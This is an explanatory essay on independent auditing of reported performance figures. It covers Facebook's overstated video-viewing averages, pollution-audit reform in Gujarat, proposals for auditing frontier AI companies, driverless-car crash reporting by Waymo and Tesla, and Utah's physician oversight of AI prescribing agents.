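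Under the proposal, assessors would take serious or unresolved problems to the company's board or another oversight body, and the company would have to publish its response to their recommendations. The most serious cases would go to a government agency if the company failed to act. Inspectors in nuclear power and meat production can already call on the law if a company shuts them out, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to have a third party audit their compliance with it each year, but the developer still hires the auditor.

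## Advertising figures and pollution audits: giving the count to a third party

An auditor has a reason to please the developer that hires it. Two other industries have tried to reduce this problem. Advertisers pressed Facebook to let outsiders check its viewing figures after the company overstated them for two years. In Gujarat, India, researchers ran an experiment in which some factories could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors.

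### Facebook's average viewing time

Facebook sold video adverts and also told advertisers how long people watched videos. In September 2016 it disclosed that it had been overstating the average viewing time, an error that had lasted two years, according to Fortune (2016). Millman quotes the company's explanation in *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*. Facebook had defined the average as the total time spent watching a video divided by the number of people who played it, but it had divided by only the number who watched for at least three seconds.

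Suppose 1,000 people start a video. 400 leave after one second and 600 watch for ten seconds, so the total is 6,400 seconds. Under Facebook's definition, the average is 6.4 seconds. Dividing by only the 600 gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. It is also longer than the ten seconds those 600 people watched, because the calculation leaves the short viewers out of the count but keeps their time in the total.

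If s is the share of viewers who reach three seconds, then

reported average = true average / s.

Meyer (2018) reports in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* that Facebook told an advertising agency it had overstated the average by 60% to 80%. An error of that size means 56% to 63% of viewers watched for at least three seconds.

The mistake could also mislead an advertiser who only wanted to compare two videos, because the formula exaggerated the average more when a larger share of viewers skipped the video. Suppose 200 people leave a second video after one second and 800 watch it for eight seconds. Its true average is 6.6 seconds, slightly better than the first video's 6.4. But the reported averages would be 8.3 seconds for the second video and 10.7 for the first, so the advertiser would probably spend more on the worse one.

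Facebook said it had fixed the error and that billing was unaffected. It introduced a new measure, "Average Watch Time", that counted views of any length. The advertising company Publicis complained to its clients that Facebook was inventing new names for what it had originally meant to measure.

Dividing the total viewing time by the number of plays would have revealed the error, but advertisers who saw only the average could not do that calculation.

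### The advertisers' lawsuit

A group of advertisers sued Facebook in 2016. Their bills had no item like the $0.99 charge that Intercom's customers can point to when a conversation solved nothing. The advertisers argued that the inflated averages had raised the price of video adverts by making them seem more valuable, according to MediaPost's *Facebook's $40 Million Settlement Over Video Metrics Moves Forward*. They also accused Facebook of knowing about the error for more than a year before telling them.

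In an amended complaint, the advertisers alleged inflation of 150% to 900% (Fortune, 2019). By the formula above, that would mean only 10% to 40% of viewers watched for at least three seconds. Facebook maintained that the case was "without merit" but agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in June 2020. It covered more than one million US advertisers who paid for video adverts between February 2015 and September 2016. The lawyers received $12 million in fees and about $740,000 for expenses. That left at most about $27 per advertiser, before the cost of distributing the money.

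The advertisers had needed almost three years, nearly 500,000 pages of documents and 11 depositions to get that far, which no single small advertiser could have afforded. Because the case settled, the court did not decide the main questions of whether Facebook had a duty to provide reasonably accurate figures and whether it had corrected the error promptly.

### What the outside measurers measure

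In February 2017 Facebook agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council, a US industry body that accredits companies' audience figures. Facebook promised to supply details such as how long each advert had appeared on screen, to the millisecond, according to Fortune (2017).

Under the Media Rating Council's policy, *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), only the Council may select and engage the accounting firms that conduct its audits, so a company cannot choose a lenient auditor. The audited company still pays, and it must accept a new audit every year, as the Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* explains.

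Facebook's first accreditation from the Media Rating Council (MRC) covered impressions, the number of times it had served a display advert. George Ivie, the Council's chief executive, called this "validating the denominator" in AdExchanger's *Facebook Gets Its First MRC Accreditation, But There's Still More To Go*. Advertisers need a reliable count of the adverts served to work out what share of them appeared on someone's screen.

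Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since gained accreditation for more of its figures. A letter from the Media Rating Council (2025) lists them, including impressions, video plays of at least two continuous seconds, and the share of plays that were visible on screen. Average viewing time, the figure that Facebook got wrong, is not on the list.

Many advertisers also hire measurement firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. On an ordinary website, these firms can attach their own code to an advert to record when it appears. On Facebook and Instagram, they rely on data from Meta. According to the Media Rating Council (2026), DoubleVerify's accreditation for those platforms covers only "Meta-measured and accredited placements" in their feeds. Integral Ad Science likewise describes its accredited work there as processing and reporting data from Meta.

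The Council is open about the difference. Its list of decisions from July 2026 puts such work under a separate heading, "Third Party Processing and Reporting". Ron Pinelli, a senior Council official, wrote in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council* that the Council does not consider a similar arrangement with Google "direct independent measurement".

An outside firm with data from Meta could redo the division that Facebook got wrong in 2016. But if Meta's app failed to record some short plays, the firm would never know about them. The Media Rating Council's auditors can cover part of this gap. When DoubleVerify first won accreditation on Facebook, the auditors also examined how Facebook collected and sent the data, according to MediaPost's *MRC Accredits DoubleVerify To Measure Facebook, Instagram Impressions*. A company that checks an AI agent using only the vendor's export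 of conversations depends on the vendor's data in the same way, but usually no auditor examines how the vendor collects and exports it.

Accreditation is also voluntary. In June 2025 the Council accredited Meta's brand safety system, which is meant to keep adverts away from harmful posts in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Three months later Meta withdrew from the yearly brand safety audits. The Media Rating Council (2025) then revoked the accreditation, along with its approval of the error rate Meta published for the system.

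Meta explained its withdrawal by saying that advertisers value third-party checks, so it had asked the Council to prioritize auditing those, according to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*. MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds* reports that Arielle Garcia of the watchdog group Check My Ads suspected Meta saw the audits as an unnecessary expense and perhaps a liability. Meta kept its accreditations for impressions and video views.

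Measurement firms sometimes leave the audit process too. In January 2026 the Council removed two Integral Ad Science products because the company did not intend to go through with an audit, according to the Council's decisions for that quarter. Advertisers at least find out when an audit stops, because the Council publishes every withdrawal.

An accredited firm can still miss serious failures. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn objects that adverts appeared on a website known to host child sexual abuse material, even though the advertisers relied on firms the Council had accredited.

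### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant three times, measures its air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant normally chooses and pays the firm.

This system already had safeguards. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But the board rarely checked the auditors' work, and the price of an audit suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480)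 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees or so.

The researchers designed a two-year experiment with the board, starting in 2009. It involved 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half stayed in the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
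- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of a typical audit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

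Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the usual system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second team measured.

For airborne particles, auditors in the usual system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. The auditors also put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that band.

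The next table covers all the pollutants, with the repeat readings taken as the truth. Its last row applies the earlier formula for an agent's reported success rate. A false success here is a reading over the limit that the auditor reported as within it.

| Readings near the end of the second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
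| Within the limit, according to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| False success rate | 65% | 14% |

The gap between the first two rows fell from 29 percentage points to 5, a drop of about 80%. The false success rates assume that auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit. Auditors in the usual system also reported pollution levels averaging 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and the reform removed about 70% of that gap.

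The result can't be due to the more honest firms volunteering for the reformed system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. When the researchers compared each firm's readings across the two systems, those from plants in the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the usual system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the smaller difference in air pollution could have been chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system enlarge the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings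 lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The researchers had only 473 plants, too few to test each change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a generous fixed fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover their cost.

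The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the usual system soon after the colleges repeated one of their readings, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

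Gujarat later adopted reforms based on the study, as J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports. (J-PAL is a research network that Duflo directs.)

Two features of the Gujarat system may not carry over to AI agents. A second team could measure the same pipe a few days later with the same equipment, but a caller's conversation with an agent happens only once, so a second reviewer can trace what happened to the caller only if the vendor and its customer have kept the records. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. No authority has comparable power over a customer service vendor that overstates its resolution rate, so honest audits alone might change vendors' behaviour less.

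### The rules proposed for AI auditors

Some of the same ideas appear in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of outside audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. It mainly addresses safety and security, but it includes harm caused by unreliable performance, which is more closely related to an agent's success rate.

The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would prevent a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. This matters because a correct calculation can rely on incomplete data, as it did when ShotSpotter's consultants recalculated an accuracy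 rate from a list that left out some errors.

Gujarat had certified its auditors and limited repeat work for years, but the audits remained unreliable. This suggests that disclosure, certification and waiting periods may not be enough, though they seem sensible. The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Brundage and colleagues go partway toward this, calling for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms.

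| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| Media Rating Council | The Council | The audited company | The Council |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, within standard terms | Not settled; alternatives to the company sought | A new oversight body |

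The proposal also grades audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Anyone who reads in 2026 that an AI company has passed an independent audit should therefore ask what the auditor had to take on trust.

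Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm. Their experience is useful, but they would benefit professionally from more demand for audits.

The term "third party" has no fixed meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include another department of the same company. A buyer who wants assessors with no stake in the result should ask who employs them as well as which team they belong to.

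Kim and colleagues also distinguish an audit, which looks for faults in a finished system, from assurance, which examines how an organisation builds and runs the system and recommends improvements. They tried their method on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found early evidence that the method was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. But an assessor who recommends a change and later judges the result is partly judging their own advice. US law limits the other services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit, and AI assessors may need a similar rule.

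### Certificates, insurance and ownership

A certificate could spare each buyer from repeating the same checks if it described what the assessor measured. For a customer service agent, a useful certificate would give the agent's version, the definition of a solved problem, the number of conversations the assessor traced and the share in which the agent solved the problem. A certificate that attested only to good procedures could be accurate whether the agent solved 40% of problems or 80%.

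The certificate would also need to expire, because vendors keep changing their agents. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major release or serious incident. Because a certificate is worth little if anyone can issue one, they also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with different tiers and specialties.

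An insurer has a stronger reason than most auditors to measure how often an agent makes costly mistakes accurately, because it pays the claims if its estimate is too low. It could demand logs, run tests and charge more for an unreliable agent. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. They also want governments that buy from leading AI companies to require explicit insurance for those risks.

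An insurer cares about mistakes that lead to claims. Suppose a bank's agent fails 60 callers in 100. It refunds five of them $200 too much each and gives the other 55 useless answers. If the bank's policy covers wrongful payments, the insurer pays $1,000 for the excess refunds and nothing for the useless answers. It therefore has good reason to count the excess refunds accurately, but no reason to count the useless answers. A low premium would be some evidence that an agent rarely makes expensive errors, but little evidence of how many problems it solves.

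An evaluator can lose its independence through its owner, even if no client pays it directly. Google sells adverts on YouTube and also supplies Campaign Manager 360, which advertisers use to count adverts, including those on YouTube. The Council audits the tool, so advertisers don't have to take its counts entirely on trust. If an AI company bought a firm that tested agents, the firm would be grading its owner's products alongside competitors' products. Those competitors might refuse to share their logs, and customers could lose a source of comparisons even if the firm's staff remained fair.

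A developer that bought a testing firm wouldn't necessarily make the firm's software worse. The developer may want better tests mainly to find faults in its own agents, and customers could go on using those tests on their own conversations. A conflict of interest arises when the firm publishes a score or issues a certificate that helps its owner make a sale. The disclosure rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* would at least reveal the connection, but customers would still need another firm to recheck the score.

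### Cost, trade secrets and scarce experts

An audit by the Media Rating Council's accountants can cost a large company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to PPC Land. Small vendors could not easily afford that, so making such audits compulsory might protect large vendors from competition. Checking an agent's success rate can cost much less. By the earlier estimate, two people can each review the same 400 conversations for about $4,800, which is less than $10 per shop if 500 shops using the same agent split the cost.

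The shared review would give the average success rate across all 500 shops. It would cover fewer than one conversation per shop, so it could not show how well the agent worked at any particular shop. Epic's models performed differently from hospital to hospital, and agents' performance probably varies between shops too, because each shop gives them different instructions and product information. A shop with unusual products should still check some of its own conversations.

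Vendors also worry that auditors will leak their trade secrets. The Council shares its detailed audit reports only with its members, the accountants and the audited company, but it requires companies to tell their customers about their methods and known errors. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. They would also let some auditors read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. An auditor checking a resolution rate seldom needs such files, since the job is mainly to trace what happened to each caller. Secrecy is a stronger objection to audits of research methods, such as METR's work at Anthropic.

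Secrecy can also protect a test. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* explains that Forum AI, an evaluation firm, publishes its standards and how it validated them but keeps its test questions private so that vendors can't tune their models to them. Outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair, but another evaluator could inspect them in confidence, much as the engineering colleges repeated the readings in Gujarat.

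Qualified people are harder to find for some audits than for others. Checking whether a bank refunded $80 takes access and patience, and the bank's staff could train someone to do it in a few days. Judging a medical summary takes a clinician. Very few people can assess the internal safeguards of a leading AI company. Kim and colleagues note that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are only beginning to emerge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small audit firms could pool their experts.

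Forum AI instead has experts write and test grading rules, which an AI judge then applies. In its trial on news reporting, two experts who assessed the neutrality of AI answers reached an agreement score of 0.72, corrected for chance. The AI judge can apply the experts' standards to far more answers than they could read, but it can't settle questions on which they disagree.

### Auditors who want to be hired again

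Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Auditors also have a reason to be honest, since they have little to sell once investors or buyers stop believing them. But few people checked the reports in Gujarat, so auditors there probably gained more from a reputation for leniency than from one for honesty.

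The settlement with Pieces allows the company to support its advertised error rate with findings from an independent auditor that it hires itself. The one advantage of letting a vendor choose its auditor is that it can pick someone who understands the product. A body like the Media Rating Council could keep most of that advantage by drawing the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. Customers could fund the audits by paying a small charge on each resolution into a central pool. At one cent per resolution, an agent with two million resolutions a month would raise $20,000 a month, enough for four reviews of 400 conversations each.

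A second firm could then recheck a random fifth of the verdicts, as in Gujarat. If the first auditor had wrongly passed 20 of the 400 conversations, the chance that the second firm would recheck none of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With only five wrong verdicts, it would be 33%. These rechecks would catch an auditor that was systematically lenient, but would often miss one that wrongly passed only a few conversations as favours.

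The vendor would still have to hand over its logs. If it refused, as Meta did when it left the brand safety audits, the only penalty under the Council's model would be losing a badge. Large customers could make access to the logs a condition of their contracts, but small ones would probably need a law requiring it.

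## Driverless cars and Utah's prescribing agents: reporting as a condition of operating

Federal law requires companies that run driverless cars on US roads to report crashes, and California can ban their cars from its roads. Utah lets a few AI agents prescribe medicine, but only if physicians first check the agents' decisions and the companies that run the agents send the state regular reports.

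### What car companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, even if the driver took over just before impact.

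The company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

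Milder crashes go into a monthly report, which the order requires only for automated driving systems. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report any physical contact. Now they must report a mild crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The law firm Sidley concludes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eases some reporting duties. NHTSA reasonably wanted to cut unnecessary paperwork, but a company's crash count may have fallen in mid-2025 without any change in how its cars drove.

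Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. They are supposed to mark only the sensitive passages of that account. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of driverless car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had redacted at least part of nearly every account, and some entirely. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund (Claims Journal, *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes*, 2020). In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to forbid the redaction of whole accounts. It also questioned why companies hide road names, which other crash databases include.

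### Why a crash count is not a crash rate

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues identified 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and 41 involving driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, would have needed 32 million miles to match that rate. If it had driven only 8 million, its rate would have been four times Waymo's, even though it had fewer crashes.

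Only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute wants NHTSA to make every company report its mileage by month and location. Waymo counts its own mileage, and overstating it by 10% would lower every crash rate by 9%. There is no sign that Waymo has done so, but outsiders have to trust its figure.

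### How Waymo arrives at 82%

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on its website. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes over that distance instead of 1,020. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its car.

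Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human drivers' crashes don't list untouched vehicles either. This makes the two sides comparable, but if a Waymo brakes without reason and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash is left out, even though Waymo may have to report it to NHTSA.

The human rate comes from police records, and Waymo adjusts it in two main ways. First, it raises the rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Second, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. These are often dense areas, where people crash more per mile. This weighting is fairer than a citywide average, but it makes the result depend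 on a model of local risk.

Teoh and colleagues read each driverless crash account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. This avoided both adjustments, and they didn't have to estimate how many crashes people fail to report. They began with 1,692 reports. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and 736 remained after they excluded those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads, or involved a car under manual control. They judged that a person might have reported 159 of the 736, or 22%, and 64 of the 159 were Waymo crashes in driverless operation.

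They found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, but the crash rates behind those two injury figures differ greatly.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) | Reduction | Waymo cars (IIHS) | Human drivers (IIHS) | Reduction |
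|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |

Waymo's crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the institute's. The institute used police counts for the whole urban area, while Waymo added unreported crashes and gave more weight to the streets its cars use. If Waymo had used its Los Angeles benchmark for San Francisco, its reported reduction there would have been 73% instead of 90%. The percentage for a single city therefore depends on the choice of benchmark as well as on how the cars drive. The overall result is more reliable because two quite different methods produced it.

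The institute's injury comparison is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and reports on another seven did not make clear whether anyone was hurt. If people were hurt in all seven, the reduction would be about 72%, or slightly more if some of the human drivers' crashes with unclear reports also caused injuries. The institute found that Waymo crashed about as often as human drivers in Austin, but that result is based on only two crashes.

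The outside check also has limits. The institute used Waymo's mileage and relied on crash accounts written by the companies. The institute's chief research officer appears on Waymo's website, under the heading "Safety Research Partners", praising the company's openness. The study is good evidence that Waymo's comparison with human drivers was fair, but it did not check the records behind that comparison. Serious omissions would still be risky for Waymo because an injured person can go to the police, an insurer or a journalist.

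Waymo has also done more than most vendors to let others repeat its work. Its researchers have published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal, and the company posts files that link each crash in its comparison to a federal report. Waymo (2025) publishes notes on changes to its data, including changes caused by the 2025 amendment.

### Which drivers, which roads and which crashes

The human drivers in both comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't by itself make a driverless car safe. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful taxi driver would want to see Waymo compared with drivers of that kind. Waymo answers that it set out to measure its cars' effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober drivers cover.

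Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re ran a stricter test using insurance claims. They compared 25 million driverless miles with human driving, both in all cars and in newer cars with better safety equipment. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for newer ones. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo took part in this study too.

The severity threshold for counting a crash can change the result more than the choice of drivers used for comparison. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds but 76% fewer injury crashes. The type of crash matters too. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In the institute's data, the Waymo car was the one hit from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

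Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, a measure that depends less on who is in the car. Empty driving also adds to the total mileage. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate would be 1.12 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger on board, still far below 3.77.

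Evidence on deaths is still limited. Human drivers in the institute's data were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about six. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance, so even half the expected number would prove little. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and the 95% reduction it reports is for fatal and serious-injury crashes combined.

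### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla mostly sells driver assistance to private owners, who must supervise it. In its safety report for the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles driven with its Autopilot system in use, compared with one per 702,000 miles for the average US driver. By those figures, driving with Autopilot would be more than nine times as safe.

Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint activated, while the US average came from crashes reported to the police, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. According to figures from Waymo and the institute, human drivers on city streets have about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, but only 1.06 in which their own airbag inflates. By this rough comparison, Tesla's method would make an average driver look nearly four times as safe as the US average. Correcting for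 this would reduce Tesla's advantage from ninefold to about two and a half times.

Drivers also use Autopilot largely on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and they are supposed to be ready to prevent any crash. Tesla has correctly pointed out that many minor crashes never reach the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, so the correction above may be too large. Outsiders cannot separate these effects using Tesla's published average.

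Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all three items that NHTSA allows companies to protect. When *The Washington Post* sued for the records, Tesla argued in 2025 that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. Rivals could learn from the records, but drivers would also benefit from knowing whether a new version crashes more often. Tesla isn't the only company that withholds details. Nearly all the driverless crash accounts that Teoh and colleagues read were partly redacted, and about two thirds of the accounts came from Waymo.

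### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also restricted its freeway service in other states while it reviewed its performance.

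None of this could affect Waymo's 82% figure, which covers only ordinary streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. Even on an ordinary street, driving past a road worker without touching anyone is not a crash, so the operator does not have to report it under the federal order.

Miles would be a poor denominator for this kind of error anyway. Suppose a company's cars meet 2,000 freeway closures in ten million miles and drive into ten of them. That is one error per million miles, which sounds rare, but it is also one error per 200 closures. The second figure is more useful to the people working in those closures. To judge whether the cars are worse than human drivers, someone would also have to count how often people drive into closures.

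The three cars on Highway 101 also show how one weakness can affect a whole fleet. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals on the assumption that crashes happen independently. That is reasonable for most collisions, but cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure. A long record of few injuries therefore gives limited assurance against a fault that appears only in a new setting.

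KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and that the company had made changes. The department acted again because the incursions continued, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The department didn't need a crash rate or a customer complaint to make this decision.

### How Utah checks prescribing agents

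A state that relies on incident reports has to let the agent operate first. Utah instead agreed with each company on how physicians would check its agent before the agent could prescribe alone. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy grants companies temporary relief from rules that would block such a service, if the agency that regulates the profession also agrees. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla Health's agent diagnoses acne in adults and issues new prescriptions, but only for a short list of topical treatments.

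Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that a physician must approve each of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions before it goes out. Physicians review decisions afterwards up to the 500th, then check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat different stages, in which two physicians approve every prescription at first. The agent can advance only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a "hard stop", a rule that blocks it from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month.

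Physicians at first review every renewal from Doctronic's agent before it reaches a pharmacist. The agent was originally to become eligible to send renewals directly to pharmacists after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed this to 250 within each group of medicines, and its office must still approve the step. Under the first rule, the agent could have qualified with 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets, which would have been little evidence of how it handled antidepressants.

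If 250 renewals contained no dangerous mistakes, that would show only that such mistakes occur in fewer than 1.2% of cases, with 95% confidence, by the shortcut used earlier for medical summaries. For Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the limit would be 3%. That limit may be acceptable for an acne cream, but much less so for a heart medicine. The state has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list.

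### Who does the checking and what the public sees

The companies employ or contract the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) refers to Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians". Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The state describes the two physicians in its model for new prescriptions as independent, which could mean independent of the company or only of each other. A physician on the company's payroll risks their own licence by approving a bad prescription, but also knows that disagreeing often will delay the product.

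Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals its agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also supply a random sample of cases with patients' identities removed, pass on complaints, and report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". It may not advertise the agreement without the state's approval. For agents that start new treatments, the state requires a report of any severe harm within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to checking every prescription.

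That rule protects patients, but it also gives the company a reason not to look hard for harm. Utah says it verifies the key figures itself, and that outside auditors and academic groups examine records of the agents' decisions. The state publishes the agreements, the lists of permitted medicines and summaries of Doctronic's reports, so anyone can see which measures it chose. Getting the full monthly reports may require a public records request.

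About three months after the launch, the state had received only two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Cases in which the agent and a physician disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so these results reflect the agent and its reviewers working together.

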